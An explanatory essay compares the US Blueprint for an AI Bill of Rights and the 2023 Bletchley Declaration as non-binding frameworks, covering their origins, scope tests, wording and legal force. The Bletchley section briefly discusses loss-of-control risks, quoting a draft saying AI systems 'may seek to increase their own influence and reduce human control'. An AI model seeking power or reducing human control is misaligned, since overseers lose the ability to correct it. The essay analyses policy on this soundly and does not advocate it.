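# The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the Bletchley Declaration as non-binding AI frameworks

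## What are the two documents, and where did they come from?

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper about how governments and companies in the United States should treat people when software helps make decisions about them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and has no power to regulate, released it on 4 October 2022. The Bletchley Declaration is an international statement on the risks of the most capable AI. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023 at a summit in England, and the UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). No court or regulator can enforce either text. Lawyers call such texts non-binding instruments, or soft law. Binding rules, or hard law, are the statutes, regulations, treaties and orders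 that impose legal duties.

Both documents are non-binding, but they differ in scope and subject. The Blueprint is a domestic US document about people affected by decisions, such as job applicants, tenants, borrowers and patients. It covers any "automated system", OSTP's broad term for software that makes or supports decisions, if the system could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The software need not count as AI, so even a simple formula that a landlord uses to score prospective tenants is covered.

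The governments at Bletchley had a different main concern, "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrow systems that could cause harm. They feared that people might misuse such models or lose control of them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Declaration also has a passage on AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and it mentions bias and privacy, but its closing agenda for joint work is about frontier AI.

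The Blueprint is one office's paper. Nobody signed it, and no company, state or federal agency became a party to it. The Declaration has a list of governments at the end, but whether they "signed" it is not a simple question, as explained below.

### From bill of rights to blueprint

The Blueprint began as an opinion piece, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, which *Wired* published on 8 October 2021 (Lander and Nelson, 2021). Eric Lander was OSTP's director, and Alondra Nelson was its deputy director for science and society. They argued mostly from cases. Facial recognition had led to wrongful arrests. Health care algorithms had discounted the severity of kidney disease in African Americans, which kept people from getting transplants. Hiring tools that learned from a company's existing staff could reject well-qualified women programmers. They thought some of these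 failures were unintentional, and blamed poor data, patchy auditing and a market in which it is easy to cut corners.

They compared their remedy to the original Bill of Rights, which Americans adopted to guard against the powerful government they had just created. Americans now needed another, they argued, to guard against powerful technologies. But the original is part of the Constitution, and courts enforce it against the government. An advisory office cannot write a document with that force, least of all one that binds private companies.

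Lander and Nelson called listing the rights "just a first step" and suggested ways to enforce them. The federal government could refuse to buy technology that failed to respect the rights, require its contractors to comply, or adopt new laws and regulations to fill the gaps, and states could do the same. They tentatively proposed a right to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights, freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited, freedom from pervasive surveillance, and meaningful recourse for people whom an algorithm harms. Most of these reappeared a year later in the Blueprint's five protections, which concern safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human being, but the Blueprint put none of the enforcement ideas into effect.

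The consultation in between began on the day of the article, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) formally requested information about biometrics, the technologies that identify people or infer things about them from a face, a voice, a gesture or a heart rate. The following month, OSTP's *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights* (2021) invited the public to two online listening sessions on biometrics and six panel events on a broader "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society". The panels, held between 15 and 23 November, covered consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care.

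*Listening to the American People*, a later summary by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), reports that OSTP received 130 responses to the biometrics request and that the two listening sessions together drew more than 300 participants. The respondents included Microsoft, Google, Palantir, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Teamsters union and the International Association of Chiefs of Police. The six organisations that co-hosted the panels were all think tanks, foundations or advocacy groups, although the panellists included executives from companies such as ID.me, which verifies identities online, and the hiring-software firm Pymetrics.

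OSTP describes the consultation as a year-long process, and it did keep meeting companies and civil society groups in private. But the public events all took place in the first two months, and written responses were due by 15 January 2022. The only formal request for evidence dealt with biometrics, a much narrower subject than that of the finished paper. The consultation was real and included people with opposed interests, but it did not systematically test public opinion on the five protections.

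When the result appeared, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, the three OSTP officials who announced it, wrote that nearly everyone who spoke up had wanted clear federal leadership. But the paper was a *blueprint for* a bill of rights, and in the legal notice at the front, OSTP calls it "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Alan Butler, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the panel co-hosts, welcomed the paper in EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022) and said the White House now had to build something from the blueprint.

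### The summit at Bletchley Park

The Declaration was produced more quickly and through diplomacy. In June 2023, just before meeting President Biden in Washington, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), he wanted to persuade Biden that Britain should take a leading role, and hoped for a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a global AI regulator based in the UK. The summit did not produce a global regulator. The UK government's official announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, had set out a more modest plan, in which governments, companies and researchers would agree on ways to assess the gravest risks from AI and keep watch on them.

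The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 people. President Biden did not attend, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) named the US vice president, Kamala Harris, among those who did, along with the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and representatives from China.

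Just before the summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed as guests 27 governments besides the British one, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry organisations and seven multilateral organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry guests were headquartered in the United States.

All the participating governments agreed to the Declaration on the first day. On the second, a smaller group met for a more practical discussion about who would test new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the European Union and ten AI developers for that session. China is not on the list, so its participation, which the British government highlighted in the first line of its press release, covered the general Declaration but not the testing discussion.

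The published text of the Bletchley Declaration has no signatures and ends with a list under the words "The countries represented were". But in the UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke of an agreement "signed by attendees", and the Australian government describes Australia as one of 28 countries "signing". Given the published text, "participating governments" is a safer description than "signatories".

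New Zealand shows how informal joining was. It was on the guest list of 31 October, but two days earlier RNZ (2023), the country's public broadcaster, had reported that officials were still working out what level of representation was appropriate, since New Zealand had only a caretaker government. Nobody represented the country, and RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) gave that as the reason for its absence from the Declaration. Chile, by contrast, was missing from the guest list but is in the Declaration. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Judith Collins, the minister for science, innovation and technology, announced the decision in the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, and the British government added a sentence beneath the original list.

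### White papers, orders, declarations and treaties

Official documents about AI come under several names, and the names are an imperfect guide to whether anyone has to obey.

The UK Parliament's *White Papers* defines a **white paper** as a policy document that sets out the government's proposals for future legislation, sometimes with a draft bill attached. American usage is looser, and the term may simply mean an office's considered view of a subject. The Blueprint is a white paper in the American sense. OSTP acknowledges in it that some of the protections would need new laws, but takes no position on any proposal then before Congress or the states.

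An **executive order** is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that such an order can have the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, but a later president can generally revoke it. Biden could have required federal agencies to act on the five protections by putting them in an order with proper legal authority, at least until a successor revoked it, whereas a white paper from OSTP could only recommend them.

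The strongest form of agreement between countries is a **treaty**. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out four conditions for one. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties; they must be states, or international organisations with the power to make treaties; international law must govern the agreement; and it must be in writing. The title doesn't matter, so a "convention", "protocol" or "charter" can be a treaty.

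An intergovernmental declaration is usually not a treaty. Governments often choose the word to signal that they are stating aspirations and taking on no duties, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* adds that a declaration may have political or moral force but that states do not sign and ratify it, so the talk of "signing" at Bletchley does not fit this definition. One exception is the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which Britain and China made as a treaty. The United Nations guide also cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which its drafters did not intend to be binding, as an example of a text whose provisions can acquire legal force through custom.

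The parties' intention therefore has to be found in the text itself, and the Bletchley Declaration makes it clear. In it, the governments "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve to work together". The declaration has no clause on ratification, entry into force or what happens if a country does nothing.

### "Trustworthy AI" before 2022

Both documents drew on earlier work. Much of the official vocabulary goes back to May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a set of AI principles. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that all 36 members adopted the principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The principles used the phrase "trustworthy AI" throughout.

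What did it mean? The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has careful definitions of "AI system" and several other terms, and none of "trustworthy". The meaning has to come from its five principles:

- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- Those who build and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
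- They should be open about how it works, so that people can understand a result and challenge it.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
- Someone should be accountable for their working properly.

Governments have since revised the wording. In 2024, for example, they added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

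The OECD's members had ethical motives, but they also saw trust as a condition for the spread of AI and wanted trustworthiness to become a selling point in the world market. Governments could endorse these aims whether they favoured regulation or growth, which helps explain why the term spread so widely. In June 2019 the G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

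The OECD text is also soft law, but it is slightly firmer than the Blueprint. Under OECD rules, a Recommendation is a political commitment, and the countries that adhere to it are expected to do their best to carry it out. OSTP attached no such expectation to the Blueprint. It cited as forerunners the OECD principles and Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, and declared the Blueprint fully consistent with both. It traced the Blueprint's ideas further back, to a 1973 report by a US government advisory committee on computer records and citizens' rights.

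The Declaration expresses the principles it inherited in a single phrase, affirming that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" without defining any of the three words. Drawing on the same principles, OSTP worked out in detail what fairness, privacy and explanation would require of a system that makes decisions about people, while the governments at Bletchley gave most of their attention to safety and security, and to models whose abilities, they admitted, nobody fully understood.

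## What does the Blueprint ask for, and of whom?

The Blueprint is 73 pages long, but its five principles take up only three. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote them in the second person ("You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems"), so they sound like rights the reader already holds. The Blueprint asks the "designers, developers, and deployers" of automated systems to put the principles into practice. About forty more pages are a "technical companion", a handbook with a chapter on each principle. Each chapter describes harms that have already happened, sets out the practices people should expect, and gives examples of laws or projects that take a similar approach.

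OSTP meant the handbook for governments at all levels and companies of all sizes. In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an interviewer suggested to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the text at OSTP, that its real target was the federal government, but he said the target was broader. The text does not single out federal agencies as addressees, but *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024), a study of how they responded, points out that the Blueprint's scope is wide enough to include their systems.

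The Blueprint is less clear about how to divide the work. Under its technical companion, whoever deploys a system should monitor it for discrimination, and whoever uses it should publish a plain-language description. But most of the other expectations fall on the "entities responsible for the development or use" of a system. A landlord, for example, typically buys a tenant-screening score from another company, and the two would have to settle between themselves who meets each of these expectations.

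### The scope test

OSTP used a two-part test to define which systems the Blueprint covers. It did not limit the Blueprint to AI, because definitions of AI change as quickly as the technology and simpler tools can do the same harm.

Under the first part, something is an automated system if it uses computation, even for only part of the process, to determine an outcome, make or aid a decision, inform how an agency implements a policy, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. OSTP excludes only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting, networking and data storage.

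The second part is whether the system could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. Rights include privacy, voting and free speech. Opportunities include education, housing, credit and jobs. Critical resources and services include health care, financial services, government benefits and honest information about goods and services.

Almost any software meets the first part, including a spreadsheet that someone uses to rank job applicants. Whether a system is in scope therefore depends mostly on the second part, which relies on the word "meaningfully", a term OSTP does not define. The second part requires only the potential for an effect, so a system can be in scope before it has harmed anyone.

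The Blueprint clearly covers tenant-screening scores. They help landlords make decisions about housing, and OSTP lists tenant-screening algorithms among its examples.

A hospital triage tool, which ranks patients by how urgently they need care, is nearly as easy to place within the Blueprint's scope. The Blueprint covers software that only aids a decision, so the tool counts even if a nurse makes the final decision. The list of examples includes predictive models that support clinical decisions, though it doesn't mention triage. A note at the top of the web version, the White House's *Examples of Automated Systems*, says the examples don't limit the scope, which extends even to systems that may not exist yet.

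A spam filter is harder to classify. An email provider could call it cybersecurity, which OSTP lists as passive infrastructure. But OSTP defines passive infrastructure as technology that does not influence or determine the outcome of a decision, and a spam filter decides which messages to hide. The second part of the test is a better reason for leaving most spam filters out, because hiding an advertisement doesn't take away anyone's rights. That changes if a benefits office runs the filter and it discards claimants' emails, or if a social media platform uses similar software to remove posts, since automated content moderation is on the list of covered systems.

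So the same program can be in scope in one setting and out in another. This is sensible, since the harm depends on the use, but owners have to decide for themselves whether their systems are covered, and no official can give them a ruling. Systems in scope don't all need the full set of measures, because OSTP wants the measures to be proportionate to the harm or the risk of it.

### Safe and effective systems

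Under the first principle, developers should consult the people a system will affect, especially early on, and reconsider the design in light of what they hear. They should then test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use and compare it with whatever it is replacing. If people do the job now, the system should match their performance before release and not fall below it afterwards. Developers should be prepared to decide not to deploy the system at all.

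After release, the organisation should keep monitoring the system, partly by hand, and be able to return to an earlier version that worked. The person responsible for the system should be senior enough to order its withdrawal. Outside evaluators, who in OSTP's view include journalists as well as auditors, should get access that the owner cannot revoke without a good reason.

One of the companion's examples is a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. An independent study then found that its predictions were worse than the designer had claimed, and that its false alarms caused "alert fatigue", in which staff become less responsive to warnings. Under OSTP's practices, which suit this case well, each new deployment may need new tests, because a model that works in one hospital may not work in another. Outside evaluators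 should also have access to the version that is ready for deployment before it is widely used.

OSTP mostly leaves companies to choose how to meet these principles. Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) tried to fill that gap with a guide to the technical research, *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Venkatasubramanian co-wrote it, so it is partly a Blueprint drafter's own account of what the principles take in practice. On safety, the guide covers two problems. An attacker may alter the inputs to fool a model, or a model may receive data unlike the data it was trained on. Researchers have training methods that help with each, and developers need to work out which problem they have.

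### Algorithmic discrimination protections

The Blueprint defines algorithmic discrimination as occurring when an automated system contributes, intentionally or not, to unjustified different treatment of people, or unjustified different impacts on them, because of their race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. The companion says equity assessments should also consider people in rural areas and people in persistent poverty, and OSTP acknowledges that its expectations extend beyond existing legal protections.

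The Blueprint asks designers to start with data that represent the local population. They should also look for proxies, variables that correlate closely with a protected characteristic, as postcode often does with race, and remove them or at least keep them from carrying undue weight. Before and after deployment, they should compare the system's results across groups. If the results disfavour a group, the organisation using the system should document the disparity and justify any continued use. The findings should go in an algorithmic impact assessment, a report that records who did the testing, what disparities remain and what has been done about them.

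The companion's best example is an algorithm that recommended patients for early medical help. It predicted their future needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower priority. Researchers found that they could reduce the bias by predicting something closer to actual need, such as active chronic conditions. The bias came from the choice of what to predict, so leaving race out of the data would not have solved the problem.

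In the Blueprint, OSTP asks for a "broad set of measures" of disparity but gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. Oesterling and colleagues imagine a company hiring four managers from a pool of applicants divided evenly among four age groups. Demographic parity, which compares the groups' selection rates, requires one manager from each group. If half of the qualified applicants are in one age group, however, equality of opportunity, which compares how often qualified people are hired, would give that group two of the four jobs. The company cannot satisfy both measures.

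### Data privacy

The third principle, data privacy, has the longest chapter in the companion. OSTP regards clicking through terms and conditions as inadequate consent. It asks organisations to collect only the data that a specific purpose strictly requires, and to protect privacy by default. Requests for consent should be brief and cover a narrow use for a limited time, and organisations should ask again if the use changes. People should be able to see, correct and withdraw their data.

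The Blueprint sets a higher standard for "sensitive domains" such as health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance. Organisations in these domains should conduct an ethical review of any use of data that might limit someone's rights or opportunities, and the review may rule out the use even if the person has consented. They should also not sell sensitive data.

The companion describes breathing machines for sleep apnoea that send usage data to the patient's insurer, which may then refuse to pay for the machine. Patients did not know that anyone except their doctor was monitoring them. This practice plainly fails the test of clear communication, but it less clearly fails the other tests, because OSTP accepts that an insurer may need health data to arrange payment, and an insurer could argue that this includes checking whether a patient uses the machine.

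Deletion is technically the hardest request. OSTP asks organisations to remove a person's data from their files and from any machine-learning model built with that data. Retraining the model without the data is sure to work, but is often too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. "Machine unlearning" covers cheaper approximations, but Oesterling and colleagues report that it has theoretical guarantees for only a few types of model, and often not for the large neural networks in popular use.

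They also point to a conflict between this principle and the previous one. To test for racial disparities, a company needs to know people's race, which is the kind of data a privacy rule would discourage it from collecting. OSTP had seen the problem, and the companion recommends keeping demographic data separate from the data the system uses, protecting them, and in some cases testing only a sample. These steps reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because somebody still has to collect the data.

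### Notice and explanation

The Blueprint says people should know that an automated system is in use, who is responsible for it, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them. Notice should come before or during use, and an explanation should come with the decision or soon after. OSTP wants organisations to check, for example by testing with users, that people can find and act on both.

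In one of the companion's cases, a lawyer represented an older client with disabilities who had lost home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawyer could not work out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility. Without notice, the client could not have known there was an algorithm to challenge.

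An explanation should also be "valid", meaning it reflects the factors that actually produced the decision. OSTP makes one of its most demanding requests for high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, where organisations should use only "fully transparent models", whose whole behaviour they can explain in advance.

Oesterling and colleagues describe two main ways to explain a model. One is to build a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. The other is to keep a complex model and approximate its reasoning afterwards, for instance by telling a rejected borrower that another $10,000 of income would have changed the result. Complex models may be more accurate, but the approximations can be wrong, and people can manipulate them. OSTP's rule for high-stakes settings excludes the second approach, so an agency might have to give up some accuracy to comply.

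### Human alternatives, consideration and fallback

Under the fifth principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human being, "where appropriate". If the system fails or makes a mistake, or if they want to appeal, a person should consider the case quickly and be able to put it right. In sensitive domains, a human being should consider the case before a system intervenes directly in high-risk matters such as sentencing or medical care. For the triage tool, a trained member of staff should therefore look at the ranking before it determines who waits.

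Oesterling and colleagues call human alternatives relatively straightforward to implement, because an organisation can add the option of a human operator. One of the companion's cases suggests it is harder than that, because staff must also feel able to use their judgement. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain medication. Even after she tracked down the explanation herself, the doctors were afraid to override the system.

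Under the Blueprint, staff should be trained against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. When a reviewer overturns a decision, the organisation should enter the new decision throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old one, and take steps to prevent the same error from recurring. It should also report how long people wait for a review, including the longest waits.

### "Should", "where appropriate" and "whenever possible"

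The five principles mainly use the verb "should" and never use "must". In the companion, "must" appears mostly where OSTP describes an existing law, such as the requirement that federal agencies let people contest their records. A rare exception among OSTP's own expectations is the sentence that civil rights and civil liberties "must not be limited by the threat of surveillance".

Many of the requests also have a qualifier attached.

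| What OSTP asks for | The qualifier |
|---|---|
| Publish the results of safety evaluations and disparity tests | "whenever possible" |
| Seek and respect people's decisions about their data | "in appropriate ways and to the greatest extent possible" |
| Do not penalise people who refuse consent | "to the greatest extent possible based on the needs of the use case" |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human being | "where appropriate" |
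| Open systems in sensitive domains to inspection, despite trade secrets | "should consider limited waivers of confidentiality" |

Each of the five principles ends with a request for reporting "whenever possible". The companion explains that intellectual property, law enforcement or national security may prevent publication, in which case the organisation should give the information to an oversight body instead. It is unclear who would receive the information from a private company that no such body supervises.

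The Blueprint had to be somewhat flexible because it applies to both ankle monitors and wellness apps. An unconditional right to opt out of every automated system would be absurd. But the organisation with an interest in the answer usually interprets the qualifier. Suppose a prospective tenant asks a landlord to ignore her score and read her references. Under OSTP's criterion, whether an opt-out is appropriate depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, with attention to broad access and especially harmful impacts. She could make a good argument from that, but the landlord would decide whether to accept it.

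OSTP does not qualify every request, however. In the companion, it states that organisations should not use continuous surveillance systems in workplaces, public educational institutions or public accommodations (businesses and facilities open to the public). A company that monitors its staff all day could not easily claim to be following the Blueprint, but it could ignore the Blueprint because the framework is not binding.

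### The legal disclaimer

Before listing its principles, the Blueprint devotes most of its second page to a disclaimer. The disclaimer states that the paper is non-binding, is not government policy, and does not "supersede, modify, or direct an interpretation of" any existing law, regulation, policy or international instrument. An agency that wants to apply a discrimination statute to an algorithm therefore has to rely on the statute. The agencies that announced actions alongside the Blueprint had to use powers they already had.

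The Blueprint says that it is not binding guidance for the public or for federal agencies, and that nobody has to comply with it. It also does not determine the position the United States will take in international negotiations. Adopting its principles may not be enough to meet existing legal requirements.

The Blueprint does not restrict anything that a government agency may lawfully do, "including law enforcement, national security, or intelligence activities", an exception that critics attacked. Some or all of its principles may be inappropriate when agencies use automated systems for their missions. Police may need to adjust or withhold notice to protect their sources and methods, although courts and existing privacy and civil liberties rules still constrain them. For defence and national security, OSTP points to the separate ethical principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence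 agencies, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible". OSTP also expects particular settings, such as school security and automated diagnosis, to need their own guidance.

Under the final clause, the Blueprint creates no "legal right, benefit, or defense" that someone could enforce against the United States, its agencies and officials, or "any other person", which includes companies. A tenant cannot sue a screening firm for violating the Blueprint, and a firm cannot defend itself in court by showing that it complied. The government also keeps its sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue it without its consent.

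Context's *AI Bill of Rights*, a generally sympathetic commentary, interprets the length of the disclaimer as a sign of "line-by-line negotiation" with parties who wanted fewer limits on the technology. This is plausible for the passages on policing and defence, which are unusually specific. It is less convincing for the final clause, since most modern executive orders, including ones that agencies have to obey, end with nearly identical wording.

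### Protections that were already law

Some of the Blueprint's protections are mandatory despite the disclaimer. OSTP says that the Constitution or existing statutes already require some of them, and that others would need new laws or new policies and practices. For example, civil rights laws already prohibited discrimination, medical devices had to meet safety requirements, and lenders had to give rejected applicants reasons. The Privacy Act of 1974 already let people see and correct many of the records that federal agencies held on them, and sue if an agency broke the rules.

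Other protections existed only in certain places. Illinois required private companies to give people written notice before collecting their biometric data. Idaho required proof that a risk assessment tool was free of bias before courts could use it in pretrial release decisions. OSTP acknowledged that the country had a patchwork of privacy laws and no comprehensive federal framework.

But OSTP did not mark which expectations were already compulsory. It cited laws only as examples, and it used "should" both for practices that statutes required and for ones it was proposing. An employer reading that hiring software should not discriminate against disabled applicants might take this for advice, even though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department had warned five months before the Blueprint's release that such software could violate the Americans with Disabilities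 Act.

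## What does the Bletchley Declaration commit governments to?

The Bletchley Declaration does not legally commit governments to anything. Its political promises are four general intentions to keep cooperating, most of which a government would find hard to break. The text published by the UK government has ten paragraphs, most of which describe what the participating governments believe about AI. The verbs best show where the text moves from stating beliefs to making promises.

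### Affirm, welcome, encourage, resolve

The declaration's most common verb is "affirm", which the governments use five times, along with one "reaffirm". They affirm, for example, that AI should be safe and that a deeper understanding of frontier risks is especially urgent. These are statements of belief, so a government that acted as if it no longer believed them could be called hypocritical, but it would not have broken a promise to act. The governments also "recognise" that this is "a unique moment to act" and that countries "should consider the importance of" proportionate, innovation-friendly regulation, which leaves a country free to consider such regulation and decide against it.

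The Bletchley Declaration uses "welcome" three times and "note" three times, including one "noting". The governments use both verbs to express an attitude to a fact or to work already under way. For example, they welcome existing international efforts on AI and note that AI can generate deceptive content. They use "encourage" once, in a request to others.

The governments state their own intentions with the verb "resolve", which appears four times. Neither "shall" nor "commit" appears in the declaration's ten paragraphs, and "commitment" appears only in the later note about New Zealand. "Must" appears once, in a clause about considering safety throughout the life of an AI system, but the clause does not specify who has to do so.

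In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, written for a workshop in Vienna, the treaty lawyer Jeremy Hill (2024) paired treaty terms with their non-binding equivalents. A treaty's "parties" become "participants", its "obligations" become "commitments", and "shall" becomes "will". By that standard, the Declaration is weakly worded even for a non-binding text. Hill's model sentence says "the Participants will do" something, but the governments at Bletchley applied "will" to their own plans only once, to announce that their agenda "will focus on" two subjects.

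Hill also gives examples of sentences stating that a text is not legally binding. The Bletchley Declaration has no such sentence. By contrast, the US-led declaration on military AI is accompanied by a description of it as "a series of non-legally binding guidelines", quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

The UK government later described the Declaration in firmer language. In its summary as chair of the summit, it wrote that the Declaration "committed countries" to collaborate further on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. A week later, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, repeated the phrase. Neither amounts to a claim of legal duty, since Hill's table lists "commitments" as non-binding. But most people don't know this convention and could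 reasonably take "committed" to mean more than the governments had put in writing.

### The risks the governments named

The governments call the two main dangers of frontier AI "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue what people actually want. The British hosts had chosen both subjects in advance. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives examples of misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological attack or cyber-attack, or to interfere with a critical system. It describes loss of control more vaguely, as a risk from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions.

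Besides cybersecurity and biotechnology, the governments mention disinformation, a problem people already cause without AI, as a risk that frontier systems may "amplify". *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper, covers the same risks and divides loss of control into two cases. In one, people gradually hand over control to misaligned systems. In the other, future systems actively reduce human control. The British government said the paper did not represent its policy, so it is not an official explanation of what the 28 countries meant.

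The Declaration's strongest statement is that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. As Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) observed in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, the governments agreed that frontier systems pose significant risks. They did not define "catastrophic", estimate how likely such harm was, or mention human extinction, which some campaigners had wanted on the agenda.

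It is also unclear which models count as frontier AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes an earlier definition from an industry body launched in July 2023. That definition covered only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that "frontier model" was an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. The governments at Bletchley wrote "match or exceed", which includes the best existing models but still sets a threshold that moves as models improve.

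The declaration's definition of frontier AI still depends on which date "today's most advanced models" refers to. If it means the best models at the time of reading, a model drops out of the category when better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before. If it means the best models of November 2023, every later model that reaches their level belongs, however ordinary it has become. The UK government, which hosted the summit, included some narrow systems because nobody could be certain how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, according to the web version of its briefing, *AI Safety Summit introduction*.

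A leaked draft dated 16 October shows that the governments softened some of this language in the last two weeks before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on the draft.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| How people should develop and use AI | It "must be" safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | It "should be" |
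| Where catastrophic harm could come from | The models' "most dangerous capabilities" | Their "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Measures for evaluating models | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

Not every change weakened the text, since the draft's "significant, even catastrophic" harm became "serious, even catastrophic" harm. The most important change concerns loss of control. The draft described an AI system that might try to gain power for itself, while the agreed text describes one that might behave in ways people didn't intend. The agreed wording covers power-seeking but also much more mundane malfunctions, so a government that thought power-seeking AI was science fiction could still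 accept it.

### What the governments asked of developers

The governments affirm that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, especially if a system is unusually powerful and potentially harmful. They list safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures" as ways to meet this responsibility. Ó hÉigeartaigh approved of this passage and noted that the developers are mostly well-resourced technology companies. Given the passage, developers can't excuse themselves by claiming that safety is mainly up to the model's users. But the governments only affirm the responsibility and don't impose it. The Declaration sets no standard for how much testing is enough and has no instructions for a developer whose model does badly.

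In their one direct request, the governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be open and accountable, in a "context-appropriate" way, about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities. The request doesn't mention results, so a company could publish a plan for testing its next model, carry out the tests, withhold an alarming result and argue that it had done what the governments asked. Whether that argument worked would depend on how broadly one interprets "accountable".

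Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, rightly calls the Declaration "a statement of intent" in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, but he slightly overstates what it asks of developers. He lists among its principles a call on them to "commit to safety testing, evaluations, transparency and accountability". The governments encouraged transparency and accountability and described safety testing and evaluations as part of a responsibility, but they did not call on anyone to commit to any of the four.

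The summit's more specific agreement on testing is in a separate UK government statement from the second day, which only ten of the 28 countries joined. According to a UK government press release, these governments agreed that they "have a role" in seeing that external testing takes place. They also hoped to share results with other countries "where relevant". A country could therefore agree to the Declaration without accepting any role in testing models.

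### The four resolutions and how to break them

All four resolutions are hard to break for two reasons. Their grammatical subject is always "we", so they assign no task to any particular government. Each also refers to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", so a government can carry it out in almost any body where it already has a seat.

The broadest resolution is to work together inclusively for safe and human-centric AI, and to promote cooperation on the whole range of AI's risks. All 28 countries already belonged to the United Nations, which had its own advisory body on AI, so they could satisfy this resolution by carrying on as they were. A government would break it only by leaving or obstructing nearly every international discussion of AI open to it, because if it left one forum, it could say that it was cooperating in another.

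On frontier AI, the governments resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and to bring in more countries. This is their most demanding commitment, because "intensify" must mean more cooperation than there was in November 2023. But the Declaration contains no measure of cooperation at that time, so only something like a collapse would clearly break the commitment. If the summits stopped and no other forum took up frontier risks, the governments would have broken it together, and it would be hard to say which of them was to blame.

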